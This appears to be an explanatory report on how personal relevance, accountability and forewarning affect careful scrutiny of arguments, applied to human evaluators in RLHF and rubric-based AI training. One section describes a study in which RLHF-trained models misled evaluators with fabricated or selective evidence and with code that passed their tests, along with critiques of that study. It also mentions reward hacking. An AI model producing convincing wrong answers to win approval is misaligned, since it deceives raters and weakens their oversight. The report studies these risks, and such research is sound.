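# Personal relevance, accountability and forewarning as ways to make people examine arguments carefully

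## Why careful reading depends on motivation, and why AI training relies on it

Personal relevance, accountability and forewarning may lead people to read an argument more carefully. Personal relevance is how much the outcome of an issue will affect the reader. Accountability means expecting to have to justify one's judgment to someone else. Forewarning means being told, before receiving a message, what position it will take or that its author wants to persuade. Social psychologists have run experiments on such conditions since the 1960s, often by giving students a short text about a policy and asking how much they agreed with it.

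The findings now also apply to AI training, where companies pay people to judge AI systems' answers and then train the systems on those judgments. Much like the student with the text, these people can weigh the content or go by how confident, long or learned the answer looks. In this report, an evaluator is anyone who judges an argument or an AI system's answer; in training work the usual words are rater and annotator. A lever is a feature of the situation that an organiser can change to make evaluators more willing to think.

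### When people think about an argument

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced many conflicting results. An expert source made a message more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others, and made it less persuasive in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that the effect of a variable like source expertise depends on how much the reader is thinking. They called this thinking elaboration, which means going over the content of an argument and relating it to what one already knows.

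Petty and Cacioppo use the example of a tax plan from the US Secretary of the Treasury. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys, recalculates his own taxes under the new rules and lists the pros and cons. Another backs the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or rejects it because he opposes every tax increase. Scrutiny can fall anywhere on a continuum from no thought about the content to full examination of every argument. The Secretary's credibility is a surface cue (a "peripheral cue" in the literature), which can sway judgment without any thought about the argument. As scrutiny increases, surface cues matter less and argument quality matters more. Argument quality means how well an argument holds up when people think about it. Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions based on scrutiny to last longer and better resist later counter-arguments.

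Motivation and ability determine where a reader falls on the continuum. The motives Petty and Cacioppo name include personal relevance, personal responsibility and a warning of persuasive intent. Ability depends on factors such as prior knowledge, freedom from distraction and a text the reader can follow.

The heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly developed in the same period, adds that people stop thinking once they are as confident in a judgment as they want to be. A rule of thumb such as "experts are right" is often enough to make them that confident. Personal relevance, accountability and forewarning can therefore work by raising the confidence people want, so that the rule of thumb is no longer enough.

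Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argued that persuasion involves one kind of process rather than two, because readers treat a source's expertise and a line of reasoning alike as evidence and draw conclusions from both in the same way. This argument has some force for evaluators, who can reasonably give fluency some weight if fluent, well-organised answers have usually been right. But training undermines that reason, because a system rewarded for fluency can produce fluent answers whether or not they are correct.

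### The three levers

Suppose a town council proposes to close a bus line. A woman who takes the bus to work goes through the council's case line by line and asks where the passenger figures came from. Her neighbour, who drives, skims the same page and notices mainly that a transport engineer signed it. The difference is personal relevance, also called issue involvement or outcome-relevant involvement. Researchers usually vary it by changing whom a policy would affect, or when, as in a well-known 1981 experiment on comprehensive exams for students.

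A member of a hiring panel is accountable if she must explain her ranking to colleagues on Friday. Knowing this, she will probably reread the applications with their likely questions in mind. It also matters whether she must justify how she reached her ranking, including what she read, compared and set aside (process accountability), or answer for whether the person she chose turned out well (outcome accountability). Personal responsibility is a related idea, but a panel member who decides alone is fully responsible for the decision even if nobody ever asks her to explain it.

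Forewarning takes effect before a person starts reading. A man shopping for a mattress might find an online buying guide sensible, but if a friend had first told him that a mattress company wrote it, he would have started reading with objections ready. Psychologists call producing such objections counterarguing. A warning may concern the author's intent ("they want to sell you something") or the position ("they will tell you to buy foam"). Petty and Cacioppo point out that motives of this sort can affect the direction of a person's thinking as well as its amount, so the warned shopper may judge the guide's good advice as harshly as its bad advice.

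### From a rating to a trained system

A human feedback pipeline is the chain of steps by which a company collects people's judgments of AI answers, checks them and uses them in training. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. The AI system writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. Evaluators say which answer is better, or score each one.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
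4. The AI system writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

No step in this chain measures correctness directly. If evaluators accept a convincing wrong answer, the reward model learns that answers of that kind score well, and training makes them more common. A little arithmetic shows how much a small lean can matter. The traditional reward model, which takes its form from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a number $r$ such that

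$$P(\text{evaluator prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose evaluators prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one 60% of the time. The wrong answer then scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Training usually maximises the score minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the original system. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a system that began by giving each answer equally often ends up giving the wrong one about 58 times for every right one. If closer reading brought the evaluators' 60% down to 45%, the system would instead give the right answer about 7 times for every wrong one. Real training stops short of this optimum, so the numbers are only an illustration, but training generally amplifies whichever preference the evaluators have.

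As of 2026, developers use RLHF alongside other methods. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback from two other sources of reward, automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks are used mainly for mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with a known solution. Rubrics are used for more open-ended tasks. They list explicit criteria, which an AI judge applies to an answer and combines into a score. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an AI model used reference answers to write a rubric for each question in medicine or science, with 7 to 20 items labeled with terms such as "Essential" and "Pitfall".

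Companies also pay professionals to write rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a project at Mercor, a firm that sells training data. Several hundred people wrote sample requests, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric detailing what made the answer ideal. Other workers then reviewed them. Each task took hours. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Lawyers can earn up to $400 an hour for teaching and grading models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

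AI judges now do much of the scoring that follows. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on one of Nvidia's models, describes a judge that assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring and ranking them. The judge's training data include human preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. According to an earlier Nvidia report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), judges of this kind generalise better than the traditional reward model and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at the task. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, by dropping the traditional reward model and training the AI system to act as its own judge, using rubric-guided data and "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Other developers, including those of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, also report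 using rubric-like criteria, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that they often document the practice only in part.

People still make direct comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work it obtains through data platforms. Even a pipeline that uses AI at most stages can depend on such choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns to write rubrics, which an AI judge grades. Human annotators provide the only part of the reward based directly on comparisons of reports. As human judgments become fewer and steer more automatic ones, a careless human judgment probably does more damage than it used to.

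### What happened when evaluators tried

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. Their models are now old and were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. In the reading task, 35 evaluators from the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage and the AI system's choice, with an argument for it. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the system before or after this training.

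For the reading task, the team used one reward model trained to predict earlier evaluators' verdicts on the same kind of question and another trained on general chatbot preference data. For the programming task, the systems were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. RLHF barely changed how often the systems were right, but evaluators approved their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them.

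| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from task verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The rise came from outputs that were harder to fault, not from lazy evaluators. Each reading verdict paid $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong; in programming, a fully confident verdict paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task for outputs from before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. After RLHF, arguments for wrong answers kept to one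 line of reasoning and cited fabricated or selective evidence that looked authoritative, while faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator thought of.

How far these results apply to ordinary training is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average passage was about 5,000 tokens long. They estimate that this made 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward little except how an argument sounded. They then reran the general-preferences setting with the full text, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed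 at around 50%. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a critique of the study by Wen and colleagues, reran one of the three settings and recruited no new evaluators. In the programming task, the software had cut off roughly a third of the prompts, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check it.

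The critique mainly concerns where the misleading answers came from, and it leaves the study as weak evidence that normal RLHF produces deception, at least for the reading task. The study is better evidence of how motivated people respond to convincing wrong answers, because the evaluators in the original experiment had the passage and had money at stake, yet still accepted many wrong answers.

Personal relevance, accountability and forewarning can increase motivation, but motivation cannot make up for missing knowledge or time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words and takes about fifteen minutes to read, but the evaluators had three minutes and used all of them. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the programming task, a student who does not think of trying a very large number will miss the bug that only such a number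 exposes, however much he wants the $9. Petty and Cacioppo predicted that a person with strong motivation but too little ability may have to fall back on simple cues such as the source's credibility.

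## How to tell better scrutiny from greater suspicion

Suppose a company warns its evaluators that AI answers can mislead, and over the next month they accept fewer wrong ones. They may have begun to check the reasoning, or they may have become more suspicious of all answers, in which case they are also rejecting more right ones. Counting the wrong answers they caught cannot show which happened. The difference matters because the reward model also learns from the right answers they reject.

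### Crossing the lever with argument quality

Persuasion researchers usually separate scrutiny from suspicion by writing two versions of a message that argue for the same conclusion, one using strong arguments and the other weak ones. Some readers of each version get the treatment being tested, such as a forewarning, and others don't. If the treatment makes people think harder about the content, they should agree more with the strong version and less with the weak one, so the gap between the two widens. If it only makes them suspicious, they should agree less with both.

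Invented numbers show why average agreement is no guide. Suppose that without the lever, readers rate their agreement with the strong version at 6.5 out of 11 and with the weak version at 5.5. A lever that improves scrutiny might move these ratings to 7.5 and 4.5, which triples the gap but leaves average agreement at 6. A lever that increases suspicion might move them to 5.5 and 4.5, which lowers average agreement by a point but leaves the gap unchanged. A researcher who tested only the weak version would see the same one-point fall in both cases. Testing both versions does require more readers, because with the same number of readers, the margin of error on a change in the gap is twice that on a change in average agreement.

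Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, explain why they varied the quality of the arguments rather than their number. Chaiken had earlier compared messages with two and six arguments, but a reader can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them. Petty and his co-authors therefore put eight arguments in each version and made the two versions equally long. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, point out that people often detect differences in quality only by assessing the content carefully.

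More thinking can also be one-sided, as with the forewarned mattress shopper. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* distinguishes relatively objective elaboration, in which a person tries to find out what is true, from biased elaboration, which favours one kind of thought. A couple comparing mortgages want the best loan and do not care which bank offers it. Parents wondering whether their child is a delinquent care a great deal what the answer is, and may think about it for hours without weighing the evidence fairly.

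For this reason, researchers often also measure what readers were thinking. In thought listing, readers spend a few minutes after the message writing down the thoughts they had while reading it, and then they or independent judges mark each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. Under better scrutiny, strong arguments should draw more favourable thoughts and weak ones more objections. If objections to both versions increase, readers are probably counterarguing whatever they see. Researchers can also use the lists to see whether anyone spotted a particular flaw, though people may forget their thoughts or tidy them up afterwards. Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022), in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, note that the method is laborious and its coding can be subjective. They used a quicker nine-question scale covering matters such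 as how plausible and important the arguments are.

Reading time is easy to record, and an evaluator who approves a long answer in four seconds has clearly not read it. A long reading time is harder to interpret. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* gives the example of a text with distracting labels scattered through it, which takes more effort to read but leaves people less able to judge the arguments. The programming students in the study by Wen and colleagues likewise took longer to evaluate a model's output after RLHF, but made more mistakes.

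Recall is even weaker evidence. It can show that people took in the text, but people can remember an argument without weighing it. In the 1981 experiment, personal relevance made argument quality matter more without changing how many arguments students remembered.

### What makes an argument strong

The test requires arguments that really differ in quality, but the usual way of choosing them has been criticised. Petty and Cacioppo ask a separate group of people to think about a pool of arguments. They class an argument as strong if it prompts mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompts mostly unfavourable ones. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, objects that this defines quality by the effect that quality is supposed to explain. If careful readers did not prefer the "strong" version, researchers could always conclude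 that they had chosen the wrong arguments. In an earlier book, he compared the finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers to the finding that bachelors are unmarried, which is true by definition.

The objection is less serious when researchers use the arguments only to measure scrutiny. The pretest shows how people respond when told to think, and the experiment then tests whether personal relevance, accountability or forewarning makes other people respond the same way without being told. The result is informative because they might not. But it doesn't show whether thinking brought anyone closer to the truth, which matters most to evaluators.

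O'Keefe suspected that the strong arguments were also better by independent standards, and called for someone to check. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002), a conference paper in argumentation studies, checked the 18 arguments that Petty and Cacioppo had used in favour of a compulsory final exam. Two judges sorted the reasoning in each argument into types and answered a set of critical questions for each type. One strong argument, for example, was that grades rose by 31% at Duke University after it introduced such exams, against 8% at comparable schools, because of harder work and better teaching. Asked whether another explanation was plausible, the judges thought that one was. Even so, 90% of their answers about the strong arguments were favourable and 3% unfavourable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones.

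The judges also found that the weak arguments were weak for two different reasons. Some gave poor reasons to believe that the exam would have the promised effect. Others promised an effect that nobody would want, such as more anxiety among students. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) reports the same problem in other persuasion studies, where some "weak" arguments amounted to arguments against the proposal. A reader who expects a policy to make her anxious hardly needs to examine the evidence to reject it. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) asked people to rate these materials. The participants noticed that the effects differed in how desirable they were, but not in how likely they were.

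The 2002 paper therefore includes an experiment in which the strong and weak arguments differed only in their reasoning. Sixty students in Nijmegen read about a new oral exam, to be introduced either at their own university the next year or in Leiden in about ten years. Every version listed the same benefits, but in the weak version the reasoning behind each one was flawed. For instance, grades had risen after the exam was introduced, but the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The flaws had no detectable effect on agreement, even among students the exam would affect. Two of the 302 thoughts the students listed mentioned a flaw.

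With 15 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the students may not have cared enough about the exam to read closely. Hornikx and colleagues cite several other studies in which people did respond to the quality of evidence, though less than to the desirability of the outcome. For the standard test as a whole, Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects by Carpenter broadly supported the model's main prediction. The evidence that relevance makes people more responsive to argument quality is therefore fairly good, but part of that response may come from noticing unattractive outcomes. Wrong AI answers can seldom be spotted that way. Their usual fault is the one tested in the Nijmegen experiment, a conclusion that the evidence does not support, and a method that passes the standard test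 may still not help people detect it.

### When the right answer is known

Many AI answers allow a more direct test. A sum is right or wrong, a program handles every valid input or fails on some, and experts can agree on what a passage means. Researchers can then use known correctness instead of the pretest and measure whether evaluators accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers who study AI advice usually call this goal appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

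Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, provides the arithmetic. It assumes that each answer leaves the evaluator with an impression of how right it seems. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. She accepts an answer if her impression of it exceeds some threshold. Let $H$ be the share of right answers she accepts and $F$ the share of wrong answers she accepts. Then

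$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) \approx 0.84$. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination: how far apart right and wrong answers are in her impressions, in units of their spread. The second, c, measures response bias, or where she puts the threshold. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two averages, negative when she accepts too readily by that standard, and positive when she is reluctant.

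Consider two imaginary levers, A and B.

| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c | Picks the right answer from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 72% |
| Lever A | 82% | 30% | 1.44 | −0.20 | 85% |
| Lever B | 63% | 30% | 0.86 | 0.10 | 73% |

Both levers cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 30%. Lever A does this by improving discrimination, while Lever B raises the threshold for accepting any answer and barely changes discrimination, so people also reject many right answers. A manager who looked only at the column for wrong answers would think the two levers equally good.

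The last column gives the model's predicted accuracy for an evaluator who must choose between a right and a wrong answer shown side by side, as in much RLHF work. This accuracy is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$, the inverse of $z$, converts a z-score back into a proportion. Lever B hardly improves it, because general suspicion counts against both answers equally.

Greater suspicion can still help when evaluators accept or reject single answers. If half of the answers are right, lever B raises overall accuracy slightly, from 65% to 66.5%. If 90% are right, it lowers accuracy from 77% to about 64%, while lever A raises it to about 81%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for setting the best threshold, based on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 90% of answers are right and both kinds of mistake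 are equally bad, an evaluator should reject an answer only when her impression is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. If errors are common or dangerous, she should be much stricter. If the only problem is that evaluators are too lenient, an organiser can tell them to be stricter and does not need a lever that makes them think.

Peh and colleagues count a caught error as a hit, whereas $H$ here is the share of right answers accepted. Switching between these conventions leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c, so anyone comparing studies has to check which convention each one uses. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same convention as this report, in which a positive c is conservative.

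A recent experiment shows response bias moving towards acceptance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusion from each source. They followed correct advice more often than the others (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). If following advice counts as accepting an answer, d′ is about 0.38 with the extra information and 0.31 without it, while c drops from −0.31 to −0.56. The extra information mostly made participants easier to persuade. They treated agreement between the two sources as a sign of correctness, although the researchers had set the system to be right 75% of the time whether the sources agreed or not.

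By contrast, in the reading task that Wen and colleagues ran with general preference data, evaluators became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after RLHF, and extra suspicion would not have restored that ability. If exactly half of the answers were right both before and after RLHF, the published error rates imply that d′ fell from roughly 0.5 to roughly 0.1.

The raw difference $H - F$, calculated without the normal curve, changes with the threshold. An evaluator with a d′ of 0.84 and a very lenient threshold ($c = -1$) accepts 92% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones. If she moves the threshold to the midpoint and discriminates no better, she accepts 66% and 34%, and the gap grows from 20 points to more than 30. A gap in average agreement between strong and weak arguments can widen for the same reason, so greater suspicion can also look like better scrutiny on the standard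 test.

The formula for d′ breaks down when someone accepts all or none of a set, because $z$ is then infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend adding one half to the count and one to the total, so that an evaluator who accepts none of five wrong answers gets an $F$ of 0.5/6, or about 8%. The formula also assumes that impressions of right and wrong answers vary equally. To avoid this assumption, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, recommends collecting confidence ratings and using them to trace how $H$ and $F$ rise together as the threshold loosens. The area under that curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it requires no assumption about how the impressions are distributed.

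On contested topics, people may also accept claims because they suit their opinions. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this myside bias as separate from how well people tell true from false and how readily they accept claims in general. A test set should therefore include both right and wrong answers that favour each side.

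### A trial with working evaluators

A company could test one of these methods on its own evaluators during ordinary work. It would randomly assign them to work with or without the method and keep pay, instructions and time limits otherwise the same, since people with more time may do better for that reason alone. If evaluators discuss the job with each other, randomly assigning whole teams would be safer.

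The organisers would mix audit items, tasks whose right answer they know, into the usual tasks. Subject experts should check the answers beforehand, because a mistake in the key would penalise the most careful evaluators. The wrong answers need persuasive explanations, since a lever that helps people catch obvious slips may not help them catch convincing errors. These can be hard to produce. When Peh and colleagues instructed a current commercial model to state a falsehood, it refused in all five runs, so they used code to insert errors into its drafts. Organisers could also collect wrong answers that the AI system gave without being instructed to, and keep those that fooled people in a pilot.

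The right answers must match the wrong ones in length, tone, layout and apparent authority. If the wrong answers were all polished and the right ones plain, evaluators could score well by distrusting polish, but they would lose that advantage on polished right answers. This risk is realistic, since people in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, relied on surface signals such as quotations in the explanations. The study found that other features predicted whether the AI was correct, including how well it had understood the question and how coherent its reasoning was. Peh and colleagues suggest including true but surprising statements, which expose evaluators who reject anything unexpected.

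Organisers also need to know whether evaluators are using an AI system themselves. In the simulations by Peh and colleagues, the model corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source. An evaluator who pastes the task into a chatbot may do very well, but her score would be little evidence of how the lever affected her own reading.

Before the trial starts, the organisers should name the change in d′ as the main result, and they should report c alongside it. After several weeks they should repeat the measurement with new audit items, keeping everyone in the same group, because people get used to a warning and stop preparing for a review that never takes place.

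The number of judgments needed is larger than one might expect. Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in $F$ from 50% to 40%, using the conventional 5% significance level. Each arm of the trial then needs

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

independent judgments of wrong answers. A fall to 30%, as with levers A and B, would need only about 90. But judgments by one person are not independent, because some people are lenient throughout. If each evaluator judges $m$ wrong answers and the correlation between her judgments is $\rho$, the requirement grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the 385 judgments become about 1,120, or 56 evaluators in each arm. They should not all see the same 20 answers, or the result may hold only for those.

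Even this would show only that evaluators accept fewer wrong answers, which both lever A and lever B can achieve. A trial of discrimination must also measure $H$, and the uncertainty in d′ comes from both shares. If $H$ stays at 80% while $F$ falls from 50% to 40%, d′ rises from 0.84 to 1.09. To detect that rise with the same power, each arm needs about 890 independent judgments of right answers and 890 of wrong ones, and more if each person judges many answers.

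## Making the issue affect the reader

To study personal relevance, researchers need readers who differ only in how much an issue affects them. Early studies often compared people who already cared about an issue with people who didn't, such as members and non-members of a campaign group. But members also tend to know more and hold more extreme opinions, and either difference could change how they respond to an argument. In 1968 the psychologists Apsler and Sears avoided this problem by telling students about a proposed change to university rules and varying only whether it would take effect before or after the students graduated. All the students could then get the same proposal, and whether it would affect them was decided at random.

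### Next year or in ten years

Petty and Cacioppo took up this method in two 1979 experiments, which Johnson and Eagly (1989) describe in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies). In the first, the message called for new visiting hours between men's and women's dormitories, either at the students' own university or at a college they hardly knew. In the second, it called for a comprehensive exam for undergraduates at their own university or a distant one, and Petty and Cacioppo also varied argument quality. Students whom the exam would affect had more favourable thoughts and agreed more than the others when the arguments were strong, but had more objections and agreed less when the arguments were weak. In this experiment, involvement could move opinion either way, depending on what the students found when they thought about the arguments,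 whereas many researchers had expected it only to make people harder to persuade.

The 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues added a surface cue. The 145 students, all at the University of Missouri, believed that they were rating recordings for broadcast quality. The new chancellor had supposedly asked various groups for policy proposals. Over headphones, every student heard the same man argue that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Three things varied, which made eight groups:

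- **Relevance.** The chancellor wanted changes for the following year, or changes that would take effect in ten years.
- **Argument quality.** The strong version relied on statistics and other data, such as a recovery in falling test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.
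- **Source.** The proposal came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.

The students noticed all three differences. On 11-point scales, they rated the strong arguments at 8.9 and the weak ones at 4.5. They rated the Commission's author only a little more qualified than the high-school one (6.8 against 5.7). Argument strength affected this rating more than the author's credentials did, raising it from 4.9 with weak arguments to 7.6 with strong ones. Students in the next-year condition rated their own likelihood of facing the exam at 5.5, compared with 2.7 in the ten-year condition. Since 5.5 is just below the middle of the scale, it seems that people don't have to be certain an issue will affect them for it to change how they listen.

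The next table gives each group's average opinion of the exam. Zero is the overall average, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

| Exam would start | Strong arguments, Commission | Strong arguments, high-school class | Weak arguments, Commission | Weak arguments, high-school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

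Averaged over the two sources, strong arguments produced about 1.11 units more agreement than weak ones when the exam was a year away and 0.34 more when it was ten years away. By contrast, the Commission produced about 0.71 units more agreement than the high-school class when the exam was ten years away and 0.12 more when it was a year away. Average agreement was almost the same at the two exam dates (0.07 and −0.03), so relevance did not simply make the students more suspicious.

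The two middle columns of numbers pair the more authoritative source with the weak arguments and the less authoritative source with the strong ones. Among students with nothing at stake, the Commission's weak case did slightly better than the high-school class's strong one, although chance could explain the difference. Among students with a stake, the strong case did better by almost a full unit. An evaluator faces much the same choice between a plainly stated right answer and a wrong one that sounds authoritative.

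These averages are rough because each group had only about 18 students. The test of whether two gaps differ gives a statistic called F, which must exceed about 3.91 in a sample of this size to be significant at the 5% level. F was 6.05 for the change in the effect of argument quality and 3.92 for the change in the effect of the source, so the evidence that relevance weakens the surface cue was only just significant.

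Petty and colleagues also surveyed 18 students who had heard no message, whose average opinion was −0.18. Only two of the eight groups differed reliably from these students, and both had a stake and heard strong arguments. The weak arguments neither persuaded students with a stake nor reliably turned them against the exam. Students recalled about four of the eight strong arguments or three of the weak ones, whether or not they had a stake, and those who recalled more did not agree more.

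Petty and colleagues give two reasons why relevance might have this effect. Weighing arguments is hard work, and an accurate opinion matters more to someone who will live with the result. People may also find it easier to think about themselves. A student who might sit the exam can picture how it would fit into her own final year, which gives her more to test an argument against.

Students who expected an exam next year agreed more with the strong version than students who expected it in ten years (about 0.63 against 0.14). Prior dislike of the exam therefore cannot be the main explanation, because it would have lowered their agreement with both versions.

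### A discussion, a new term system and a razor

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of stake. She told students at the University of Massachusetts that they would come back to discuss a topic. They then read an interview about either that topic or a different one, in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and gave either two or six arguments for his position. Students who expected to discuss the topic they had read about found six arguments more persuasive than two, and his praise or insults made no reliable difference to them. The other students were influenced by the praise or insults but not by the number of arguments.

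However, finding a reliable effect in one group and not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. When Chaiken tested the difference directly, chance could easily explain it (p = 0.24 for the arguments and 0.25 for the administrator's likability). Other measures gave clearer evidence of closer reading. Students who expected a discussion spent longer on the interview and remembered more of its arguments (2.4 against 2.0). About ten days later, a caller posing as an opinion pollster asked students for their views again. The opinions of those who had expected a discussion had held steady, but students who had agreed with the likable administrator without expecting a discussion had lost about a third of their initial opinion change.

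Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, varied the date instead. The university would switch to a trimester system in either 1981 or 1985 if a committee approved. Students read five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one from a likable speaker. When the switch was distant, the likable speaker changed opinions more, by 4.7 points on a 15-point scale compared with 2.2. When it was close, the unlikable speaker changed them more, by 3.7 points compared with 2.8, but this difference was not reliable. The date significantly affected the difference between the speakers (F = 4.30). Relevance removed the likable speaker's advantage, but did not clearly give one to the speaker with more arguments.

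Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, varied how relevant an advertisement was to its readers. They gave 160 students a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for an invented disposable razor called Edge. Half the students expected to choose a razor as a free gift afterwards, and read that Edge would soon be test-marketed in their own city. The other half expected to choose a toothpaste, and read that Edge was being test-marketed only on the East Coast. The strong version of the advertisement claimed, among other things, that Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, while the weak version said that it floated in water. Either two famous athletes or two unknown Californians endorsed the razor.

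Students who were about to choose a razor responded much more to the arguments than those choosing a toothpaste, and the athletes' fame had no detectable effect on them. They recognised and liked the athletes as much as the toothpaste group did, so they had noticed them but gave their fame no weight. Both groups expected a gift, so a general feeling that the session mattered cannot explain the difference; the stake had to concern the product they were judging. The ratings below are averages over the groups in each experiment.

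| Experiment | What gave readers a stake | Advantage of the better-argued case, without and with a stake | Advantage of the more appealing source, without and with a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues, 1981 (standard units) | The exam would come next year, not in ten years | 0.34 → 1.11 | 0.71 → 0.12 |
| Chaiken, first experiment (15-point scale) | They would have to discuss the topic | 0.82 → 1.70 | 1.41 → 0.60 |
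| Petty and colleagues, 1983 (9-point scale) | They would choose a razor and could soon buy this one | 0.86 → 3.12 | 1.11 → −0.22 |

In Chaiken's experiment, the "better-argued" case was the one with more arguments. The scales also differ, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared between rows, but the direction is the same in all three.

The razor experiment also produced some general scepticism. Students with a stake liked the Edge razor less on average (0.31 against 0.99 on a scale from −4 to 4). The drop came from the weak advertisement, whose rating fell by about 1.8 points, while the strong one's rose by half a point. But wrong AI answers are seldom as easy to fault as the weak advertisement, which gave floating as a reason to buy a razor.

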